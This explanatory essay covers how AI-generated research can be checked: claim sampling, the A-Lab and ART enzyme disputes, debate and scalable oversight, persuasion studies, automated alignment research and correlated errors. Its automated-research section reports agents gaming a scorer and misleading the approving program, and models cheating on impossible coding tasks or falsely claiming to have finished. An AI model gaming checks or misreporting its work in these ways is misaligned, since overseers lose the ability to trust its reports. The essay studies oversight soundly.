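The test covered only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were grading. They may also have preferred their own approach. A rerun of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same failings, which makes it less likely that one model or its software caused them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers with newer models, which may well do better.

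### How many claims to check

Few people will repeat every analysis in a long report. If they choose claims at random, a modest number is enough to put a limit on the error rate. Suppose 5% of the claims are wrong. Each randomly chosen claim then has a 95% chance of being right, and the chance that 59 in a row are all right is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

If someone checks 59 randomly chosen claims and finds all of them correct, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all the claims are wrong. A sample of 58 is just too small, because the chance of finding no errors in it would be 0.051 if 5% of the claims were wrong. Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 claims, all correct, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. Anyone who wants to allow for one wrong claim and still show that the error rate is below 5% needs to check 93, and has to decide on that number before starting.

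The calculation fails if the sample isn't random. A reader who checks the claims with the clearest citations will mostly pick data analyses and statements about the literature. In Kosmos's reports, that would leave out the claims that are wrong most often. Letting the AI system suggest which claims to check is even worse.

A random sample can also miss the errors that matter most. Suppose a report on a drug makes 1,000 claims, and the only wrong ones are the ten about the safe dose. The error rate is 1%, so the report would meet the 5% limit, and a sample of 59 claims would miss all ten errors about 54% of the time. It makes more sense to check every claim that could do serious harm if wrong and sample the rest.

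The result also depends on how good the checks are. If a checker notices only half of the errors, 59 clean results support an error rate below 10%, not 5%. If all the claims come from the faulty blood-pressure monitor, a checker who compares them with that monitor's readings will pass every one, however large the sample.

### The A-Lab's new materials

In November 2023 Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Its 58 targets were compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly so. Software trained on published work suggested a recipe for each. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and X-rayed the product. Other software compared the X-ray pattern with the pattern expected for the target, and if the target hadn't formed, the system tried another recipe.

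Leslie Schoop of Princeton, Robert Palgrave of University College London and their colleagues examined the A-Lab's products one by one and concluded in 2024 that the lab had not discovered any new materials.

Everyone agrees that the robots made something, but there is disagreement about what it was, and much of it concerns where the atoms sit. Suppose a calculation predicts an oxide in which magnesium and nickel atoms each have their own places in the crystal. If the two metals instead share the same places at random, the powder is a mixture chemists have long known. The two versions contain the same elements in the same proportions and can have very similar X-ray patterns. The ordered version should have some additional peaks, but they may be faint.

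Schoop and Palgrave's team judged that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds of this disordered kind. They also found that the automatic analysis often matched the X-ray data poorly, and concluded that such software was not yet reliable. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

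The critics have the better argument about whether the materials were new. A known mixture explains the data at least as well as a new compound does, so claiming a discovery required evidence that could tell the two apart. A more sensitive measurement, for example with neutrons, might have provided it. The critics did not show that the predicted compounds can't exist, and someone may still make them. Ceder's defence is reasonable when applied to the robots, which ran for 17 days and carried out the recipes. But the figure of 41 came from the analysis software, a weak scoring program of the kind that AlphaEvolve exploited.

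The X-ray data were available, so critics who knew the chemistry could find the problem using the first of the five checks, without making any of the powders again. A second laboratory that repeated the recipes and used the same software would probably have reported the same 41 successes.

### The enzyme system

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) describes the work as done "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

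The agents were looking for unusual *reverse transcriptases*, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026), about 950 agents searched more than 200,000 of these enzymes in roughly 21 hours, narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20 and wrote a detailed report on each. One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats next to the gene for one of the enzymes. The row resembled part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. The agent counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for an earlier description.

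Anthropic named the system ART. The enzyme was already known. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System*, the company claims only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and a neighbouring protein as parts of a larger system.

Anthropic's scientists then tested whether cells copy the repeats into RNA. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* explains that they first reanalysed data from a 2022 experiment on a virus called SA1 and found many small RNA molecules from the repeats. They then put the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria and found small RNAs there too, which is good evidence that the repeats produce RNA. But the scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses those RNAs, and nobody knows what the system does.

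Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company suspected it had found a new gene-editing mechanism. He was more careful at the UN Security Council the same day, calling the finding "preliminary", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. The evidence so far is about RNA, so a claim about gene editing is a guess based on a resemblance.

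Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says that he first found the enzymes in 2022, and that his group identified the small RNAs more than a year before the announcement, using the same 2022 data. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude.

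Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART. It also said that its molecular biology team had no access to users' conversations and that Claude had not been trained on them.

Mestre does not accuse the company of taking his work deliberately. "I cannot demonstrate that," he told CNN, in an article that Scripps News republished (*Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He thinks information about his work may have reached the model through training, but he finds it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists brought more prior knowledge and direction to the search than the announcement suggested.

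If Mestre's account is right, the finding itself becomes somewhat more credible, because a second group has seen the same thing. That support is limited, since both groups used the 2022 data and would share any flaw in them. The *E. coli* test partly makes up for this limitation.

Mestre's account weakens the claim to novelty. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description, which is compatible with everything Mestre says about his unpublished work. An agent that searches the literature can't find a draft dissertation on someone else's computer. The company could have asked the few groups that specialise in these enzymes, but it would have had to reveal the finding before publication. Dated drafts could now show who saw the repeats first. Amodei also said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system, so several groups were working close to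 the same result.

It is harder to establish whether Claude found ART with little help. The full instructions and the agents' logs would show how much direction the scientists gave. Anthropic could also rerun the search several times with the original instruction and count how often ART is among the 20 reports. To test whether Mestre's drafts had leaked to the model, it could use an older model whose training ended before he first uploaded anything about the enzymes. If the older model also picked out ART, a leak would not be needed to explain the finding. If it didn't, the result would be unclear, because an older model might just be worse at the task.

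Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that the system had so little human direction. He notes that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that the lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Experts like these know which enzymes are worth searching and which of 20 reports deserves an experiment. Finkelstein also expects many scientists to hesitate to give such tools unpublished results, a worry that also followed the Navier–Stokes dispute. If scientists withhold those results, AI systems will be even less likely to recognise that somebody already knows a result.

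### Whether automated laboratories help

Human scientists did all the experiments on ART. If robots did them, the fourth check might become much cheaper. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) treats systems that combine computation with physical experiments as a separate category, and argues more generally that a scientist's role can shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it.

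Robots increase the number of experiments that can be done. The A-Lab tried to make 58 materials in 17 days, or 3.4 a day. At that rate it would need about 305 years to try all 380,000 materials that GNoME predicted to be stable, but 100 such laboratories could do it in about three. They would also produce about 340 X-ray patterns a day. If the software that reads the patterns is unreliable, chemists would have to look at them, and research would be limited by the number of people available to interpret experiments instead of the number available to do them.

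How much a robot helps therefore depends on how easy its measurements are to interpret. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude can design proteins that bind to chosen targets as well as or better than leading human experts. Whether a protein binds is a fairly narrow question, and a machine can test hundreds of designs in the same way. A laboratory can also include proteins known to bind and others known not to, in order to detect a faulty instrument. What ART does is a much more open question, and answering it may take a series of experiments, each depending on the last.

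A robot can record every temperature, quantity and waiting time, which makes it easier for another group to repeat the work exactly. But two runs on the same machine share its faults. For the fourth check, it's better to send the recipe to a laboratory with different equipment and analysis software.

Biologists also disagree that robots will soon take over lab work. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told CNN that "we aren't really close" to a robot that can do the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. Anthropic says it is investing in hardware that would let AI agents operate physical devices safely. Elani's point is strongest for new kinds of experiment, where nobody has yet worked out the steps for a machine to follow.

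Some experiments would take a long time even with perfect robots. Faster lab work won't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years to see whether a drug prevents strokes. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 such drugs in an afternoon, but there are only enough money and patients for ten trials. Someone has to choose the ten, and until those trials finish, the only evidence about the other 990 will be the arguments for them.

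## Judging arguments that no test can settle

Some questions have no equivalent of a drug trial, which may take five years but ends with a result that counts for more than any argument about the drug. No experiment can show whether it is good to create more happy people, and nobody can run the next fifty years twice to compare two strategies. A forecast about 2056 can't be checked until 2056, which is too late for anyone who has to act on it now. The obvious way to test a plan for making AI safe is to deploy the AI and see whether it does harm, but that could be disastrous.

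People who hope AI will extend human thought often care most about questions that no test can settle. If AI systems help only where a proof checker or a laboratory can confirm the answer, people will get many more theorems and drugs but little help in deciding what to do with them. For questions without such a test, someone has to read and judge the arguments, which is the weakest form of checking. *Scalable oversight* is the name for methods that let a weaker judge supervise work by a more capable system.

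### A valid argument that settles nothing

Population ethics, the part of moral philosophy concerned with how many people there should be and how well off, illustrates the difficulty with a version of an argument that Derek Parfit published in 1984. The argument starts with a billion people whose wellbeing is 100, on a scale where any life above 0 is worth living. The first change adds another billion people at 10 and raises the original billion to 101. Nobody has lost anything, so this looks like an improvement. The second change puts all two billion people at 60. Total wellbeing rises from 111 billion to 120 billion and the worst off gain a lot, so this looks like an improvement too.

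After nine rounds of the same two changes, in the same proportions, there are 512 billion people with a wellbeing of about 1. If every change was an improvement, this population, with lives barely worth living, is better than the original billion people at 100. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

Lean could easily confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises. But people want to know whether to accept the conclusion or give up one of the premises, and philosophers have disagreed about that for more than forty years. Suppose an AI system writes a 300-page book arguing that adding people with lives worth living isn't always an improvement, even when everyone else gains. How could a reader tell whether the book is right?

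### Whether judging is easier than producing

Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that AI systems do much of the research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) while people evaluate the results. This works only if evaluating work is easier than producing it, and Leike thinks it usually is. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and customers can compare phones they couldn't build. He told 80,000 Hours that the same holds for alignment research.

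His best evidence from research is the NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet the committees agreed on 77% of their decisions. That agreement shows some signal, but less than it seems to, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree on 62.5% of them, mostly by rejecting the same ones. The committees could also agree on a decision and both be wrong.

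The AI safety researcher John Wentworth disputes the general principle that checking a solution is easier than producing one in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He argues that people tend to get this intuition from problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. As a counterexample, he points out that anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it stops.

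Several people replied that if you can't tell whether a program stops, you can send it back and ask the producer for one that comes with a proof. One reply suggested a better counterexample, a number that is the product of two primes. Producing one takes a single multiplication, but somebody who sees only the product has to factor it, as Cole did. Even here, the check is quick if the producer supplies the two primes. The dispute is then about which claims can have a certificate like Cole's factors, and nobody knows what a certificate for a book on population ethics would look like.

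Another exchange concerned how many errors a checker has to catch. Wentworth wrote that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if a missed error carried the death penalty. His critic answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers either, and that delegating work requires only a meaningful chance of catching a bad job. That is a good answer when there are many jobs and each mistake is tolerable, but a much weaker one for a plan to control a very powerful AI system, where a single missed flaw could be disastrous.

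The example of the book on population ethics partly supports each side. Suppose a critic points out that the book's theory also makes it wrong to have a child who would live happily and harm no one. The critic may have needed months to see this, but a reader can confirm in an hour that it follows, so finding faults works much as Leike says. But to accept the theory, a reader has to know that no objection to it is fatal, including those nobody has thought of yet. The reader also has to decide whether the implication about the child is bad enough to reject the theory, and the critic's work doesn't help with that.

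Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would struggle too, because anyone who found a solution would be unable to convince the others. Conceptual work may be almost as hard to evaluate as to produce. He writes in the same essay that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given conceptual piece is real progress.

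Wentworth explains in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* why it matters who is right. If checking solutions is generally easy, people can safely delegate almost anything. If it isn't, they will get good work on whatever they can check and may not notice how bad the rest is.

### Smaller questions and AI critics

One way to help a judge is to break the question into parts. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes *factored cognition*, in which a person splits a hard task into subtasks that each take a manageable amount of time. For the 300-page book, the steps might be:

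1. List the book's main claims and how they depend on one another.
2. Give each claim to a different reader, with only the pages needed to judge it.
3. Split any claim that a reader can't judge in an hour, and repeat.
4. Combine the answers to see whether the conclusion stands.

Splitting the argument into parts would work well for its historical claims, arithmetic and logic. It would probably not help with a claim such as "a life barely worth living adds nothing of value", which has no smaller parts that are easier to judge. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect the same problem in alignment research. One subtask might be to decide how much an experiment on a small model deliberately made to misbehave reveals about a powerful one, and experts can disagree about that however narrow the question is. The researchers still think splitting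 is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true.

AI critics are a second kind of help. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gives the example of a language model that writes an entire code base. People are bad at finding all the bugs, but if another model points to a possible bug, they can much more easily tell whether it is real. In an OpenAI study that he cites in his 2022 essay, people found 50% more flaws in a text when a model helped them.

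A reader who finds 50% more flaws with a critic's help can still miss most of them. If the reader would find 20 out of 100 alone, they find 30 with the critic and miss 70. A critic can also raise false objections that sound convincing, and a reader who can't tell these from real ones may reject a good argument. One solution is to let somebody answer the critic.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems by having them argue against each other:

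1. Two systems receive the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge decides which one said the most true and useful things.
4. The winner gets a reward and the loser an equal penalty.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debating where a human judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination, because each system has a reason to raise the strongest objection to the other's answer. A debater needs to refute only one of its opponent's claims to win, so the debate can follow a single line of argument instead of covering all of them.

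The proposal depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the best strategy for both systems is to tell the truth, and they may give the same answer.

The mathematics behind debate is encouraging. Suppose the judge is a program that makes no mistakes but has limited time. This judge can settle questions in NP when one system supplies answers, and every question in PSPACE when two systems debate perfectly. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer with unlimited time could answer using an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. Researchers widely believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. Interactive proofs can also settle every question in PSPACE.

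Counting primes shows how a short debate can replace a long calculation. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice claims there are 26. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. There are 15 up to 50 and 10 above it, so at least one of her figures must be wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong figure, Alice splits it again, and they continue until she is claiming that a single number, such as 91, is prime. The judge only has to check that number, and 91 is 7 × 13. This takes at most seven rounds. For all the numbers below 2⁶⁷ it would take 67 rounds, although no computer could check them one by one in a reasonable time.

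Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. Then two systems that could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels to argue for different digits. One of them always argued for a wrong answer, but the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

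These results depended on the rules. The lying system had to name its false digit at the start. When it could change that digit during the debate, the judge's accuracy was only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Neither system could lie about the pixels, so the judge always had some reliable evidence.

A judge can check a claim about an image by looking at a pixel, but a debate about population ethics may end on a question the judge can only answer with an opinion, such as whether adding a billion people at a welfare level of 10 is an improvement when everyone else also gains. Irving and colleagues accept that someone could trust debate for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They worry that judges will favour what they already believe, since people tend to rate an argument by whether they like its conclusion. They suggest testing this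 on subjects where people's first answers are known to be biased, to see whether longer debates reduce the bias.

### Obfuscated arguments

Debate can also fail on questions that do have a definite answer. Lucas, for example, showed that Cole's number was composite long before Cole found its factors. In an imagined debate in 1890, Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains an actual factor. Bob knows from Lucas's method that she is wrong about at least one range, but he doesn't know which. If he picks one at random, she will probably be right about it, and he will lose.

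Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. The dishonest debater splits an easy question into hard ones, and the honest debater can't find the flaw even though both know it exists. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that such arguments also appeared spontaneously in earlier experiments. The PSPACE result doesn't rule them out, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and with that power Bob would find the factor.

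*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) had already introduced debates that an honest system can win with a realistic amount of computation. But those debates require someone to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge, which loses much of the advantage of following a single line of the argument.

The 2025 protocol changes Bob's job. He no longer has to find the flaw, only to say how likely each claim is. Alice is now the *prover* and Bob the *estimator*:

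1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the answer.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few smaller claims that support it.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each of them.
4. The prover picks one claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. That claim is the next one to be split.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the last small claim.

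The prover earns points by showing that the estimator's probabilities contradict one another or differ from the human's verdict, and larger errors earn more points. In the debate about Cole's number, Bob can say that each of the ten ranges has a 10% chance of containing the factor. Whichever range Alice picks probably doesn't contain it, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that range into ten, he is off by about one percentage point. She can't show a large error, so her obfuscated argument earns her very little.

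Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this against any prover with a limited amount of extra computation. The amount depends heavily on how many claims the prover makes at each step. The bound for q claims contains the factor 2³ᵠ, which is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten.

But the protocol also lets Bob cast doubt on a correct argument by giving many of its claims slightly low probabilities. An honest prover can therefore be sure of winning only with a *stable* argument, one that small doubts about its parts can't overturn. The paper measures stability with a number ρ. If each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of failing. For example, suppose the claim is that a majority of studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of those two-thirds would have to be wrong before the majority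 disappeared, which gives ρ = 4.

Parfit's argument is less stable. It consists of 18 comparisons, two in each of the nine rounds, and fails if any of them is wrong, so ρ = 18. If each comparison has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 90%. It would be about 60% if the errors were independent, and perhaps only 5 or 10% if each of the two principles behind the comparisons is either right in every round or wrong in every round. Much of philosophy consists of long chains like this. When a prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them even if they are correct. Rejecting a correct argument is safer than accepting a wrong one, but it could leave people without answers to the questions they most wanted help with.

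The paper's own history shows how hard arguments are to check. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three of the present paper's authors found the error and corrected the definition.

### Experiments with judges

Most experiments on debate use questions whose answers the researchers know, so that they can score the judge. The researchers usually imitate a more capable system by giving the debaters information that the judge lacks. In two studies, human debaters argued over questions about short stories. Debate didn't help the judges in the 2022 study, who could read the story for a limited time, but it did help those in the 2023 study. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists the 2023 researchers' explanations for the difference: their judges couldn't see the story at all, could question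 the debaters, and could continue the debate for as long as they liked.

In the 2024 paper, language models replaced human debaters and were trained by debating copies of themselves. As its title indicates, judges became more accurate as the models got better at winning. Supporters of debate would hope for this result, since training the models to win could just as easily have made them better at lying.

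The main weakness of these studies is that hiding a story from the judge is much like hiding an image. A debater can quote the passage that proves the point, and the judge can understand it at once. A philosopher's disagreement with the book on population ethics doesn't come from missing a passage. The evidence so far covers judges who know less than the debaters, and it may not apply to judges who are less able to follow the reasoning.

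### Persuasion without a right answer

A judge can also change their mind without learning anything true. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the first study, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, before and after talking to a persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000.

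The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved them a further 4.6 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. In another study, the AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

Hackenburg and colleagues then looked for the source of the AI's advantage. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the amount of information it can supply. Few people can check several replies of nearly 300 words during a short conversation, so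 they have to decide largely by how convincing the replies feel.

The attitude studies measured agreement and had no correct answer to score it against, so they can't show whether people ended up with better opinions. This is worrying for anyone who relies on human judgement to supervise AI, because a system trained to win a judge's approval gets the same reward for a good argument as for a merely convincing one. The AI's advantage was also larger with people who knew less about the issue, and a person judging an AI system's philosophy or strategy will often know less than the system does.

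Debate is meant to counter this by giving the AI an equally persuasive opponent, whereas the people in these studies heard only one side. That should help unless the false answer is easier to make attractive. As a simple precaution, a debate could limit both systems to short, slow messages, which reduced the AI's persuasive effect by about 4 points in the experiment. This would also cut useful information, so it makes most sense when the judge can ask for more.

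### Automating research on AI safety

Alignment research includes both measurable problems and arguments like those Parfit's readers face, so it is a good place to see how far automation gets with each. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten problems that people can already measure, including deception, *sycophancy* (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

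For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train a small model with it for about half an hour, and receive a score from a separate program. On each of three to five tests, the program measured what share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the method had closed. The score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed 40% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scored zero, rather than the 27% that an ordinary average would give. This stopped the agents from neglecting any test.

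The top method for each of the ten problems beat the original model on a further test that the agents never saw, and the gains also appeared in models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. Their ideas covered seven of the problems, and the agents found a better method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because each person's idea was tried once while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

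A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a lucky score. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a test, and eight involved attempts to mislead the program that approved methods; some cases fit more than one group. None of the 39 became a reported method. But the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may share the agents' blind spots. Chen and colleagues also note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

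They limit their conclusion to problems with public tests or automated audits. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He expects people to evaluate empirical alignment research fairly well because it resembles ordinary science, which has a good record. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate because people have to rely mainly on thinking about it, which he considers a comparatively weak method. He hopes that automated empirical research will come first and help people automate the rest safely.

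The results from August 2026 fit the first half of that plan. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, doubt that the second half will follow, because they think empirical work already depends on judgements that people make badly. For example, somebody has to decide whether a lower score for deception on a small model means a much more capable model will be honest. Experiments eventually corrected physicists' belief that light needs a medium to travel through, but a mistake about a powerful AI system might first be revealed by the disaster that the research was supposed to prevent.

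They also explain why AI research that has passed human review can be more misleading than human research. Suppose a system's early reports contain 100 errors, of which reviewers can spot 80. Training on the reviewers' feedback removes 90% of those 80 and none of the other 20. The new reports are much better, with only 28 errors, but reviewers can't spot 71% of them. Reviewers who now find only 8 errors will naturally trust the reports more, while the 20 they can't spot go uncorrected.

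Their worry applies even if no AI system deliberately sabotages research, because present systems already misreport their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished. People can catch this in coding by running the program, but they would have much more trouble catching a false report that a plan is safe.

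### Training on questions with known answers

Philosophy is even harder to automate. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, argues that nobody knows how to train an AI system to do philosophy because nobody can say what makes philosophical reasoning good. He worries that AI will speed up technology much more than philosophy, and that people will have to make permanent decisions about the future before they understand what they should want. People do sometimes recognise a good philosophical argument without being able to define one, so his conclusion isn't certain. But Hackenburg's results suggest that their judgments would be a poor basis for training.

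Bowkis and colleagues suggest working with tasks that are hard to judge but have a known answer. An expert can grade a task that a non-expert can't, so researchers can test whether debate or an AI critic brings the non-expert closer to the expert's grade. They can also give a model the early notes from a research project that finished after the model's training data ends, and see whether it reaches the conclusions that people did. Third, one team could use AI to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them, much as the *BMJ* studies tested human reviewers.

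These experiments would show which methods of oversight fail, and a method that fails on known answers shouldn't be trusted on unknown ones. Passing is weaker evidence, since people often settled the questions with known answers because a test became available, and the questions still open may be harder to settle. An expert can grade a student's essay on Parfit for errors of logic and scholarship, but can't supply the right answer to the paradox.

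Long-range forecasts are a little easier to judge, because a forecasting method can be tested on the past. Someone could train a model only on text from before 1990, ask it about 2020, and score thousands of its predictions. No later material could be allowed into the training text, and the predictions wouldn't be independent, since one unexpected event such as a pandemic can make many of them wrong at once. Good results would still be a reason to take the model's method seriously for forecasts about 2056, as long as AI doesn't change the world so much that the years from 1990 to 2020 are a poor guide.

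## How much confidence several checks add up to

Most checks miss some errors, whether a referee is reading a proof or a judge is listening to a debate. A second check can catch most of the errors the first one missed, but it will catch hardly any if both tend to miss the same things.

### Two checks on 1,000 results

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 results, of which 100 are wrong. A check catches 80% of the wrong results but also rejects 5% of the right ones. It accepts 20 wrong results and 855 right ones, so 2.3% of the 875 accepted results are wrong.

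A second check with the same rates is *independent* of the first if it is as likely to catch an error that the first check missed as any other error. It then catches 16 of the remaining 20, which leaves 4 wrong results among about 816. If 10 of the 20 got through because of a weakness that both checks have, the second check misses all 10 and catches 8 of the other 10, which leaves 12 wrong results among about 824.

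| Checks | Wrong results accepted | All results accepted | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| One | 20 | 875 | 2.3% |
| Two, independent | 4 | 816 | 0.5% |
| Two, with a shared weakness | 12 | 824 | 1.5% |

A *shared-cause error* is a mistake that two checkers miss for the same reason. If two referees learnt a false lemma from the same textbook, neither will object when a proof uses it.

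More checks with the same weakness soon stop helping. A third check lowers the share of accepted results that are wrong to about 1.3%. A fourth raises it slightly, because the 10 shared-cause errors always pass while each check rejects 5% of the right results that remain. After ten checks, 1.8% of the accepted results are wrong, and the checks have rejected 40% of the right ones.

People can measure how much two checks' misses overlap by running both on results already known to be wrong. If each check misses 20 out of 100, about 4 wrong results would get past both if the checks failed independently. If 12 do, the checks probably share a weakness.

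This is much harder for very reliable checks. If each of two checks misses one error in 1,000, multiplying the rates suggests that both will miss only one in a million. A shared weakness that lets through one error in 10,000 would make the true figure about 100 times higher, but people would need tens of thousands of known errors to notice it. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* reaches a similar conclusion about software that lives depend on. Experiments can't show that separately written programs fail independently at the very low failure rates such software needs, and the other arguments for independence aren't strong enough to justify assuming it.

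### Programs that fail together

Engineers hoped to get reliable software from *N-version programming*, in which several people write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether the versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of an anti-missile program that had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program they had good reason to trust.

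Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, while the published statistics imply that independent failures would have produced only about 126. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The common faults turned up at both universities, so the students had not simply picked up bad habits from the same teachers. One of these faults involved three points on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two can lie in the same direction, at an angle of 0 degrees, or in opposite directions, at 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the second possibility. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones.

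Knight and Leveson also warned that their result might not extend to other applications. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Two or more of their 48 programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 is enough to contain them.

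Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one bad program accounted for more than half of the 387, and two good programs can easily outvote it. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed, so the rest must have averaged about 416 failures each. In those groups, at least two programs usually made the same mistake, so the majority answer was wrong.

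### Language models that agree on wrong answers

Different language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choice would give 33%. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because a tempting wrong option can mislead people too. But the more accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them.

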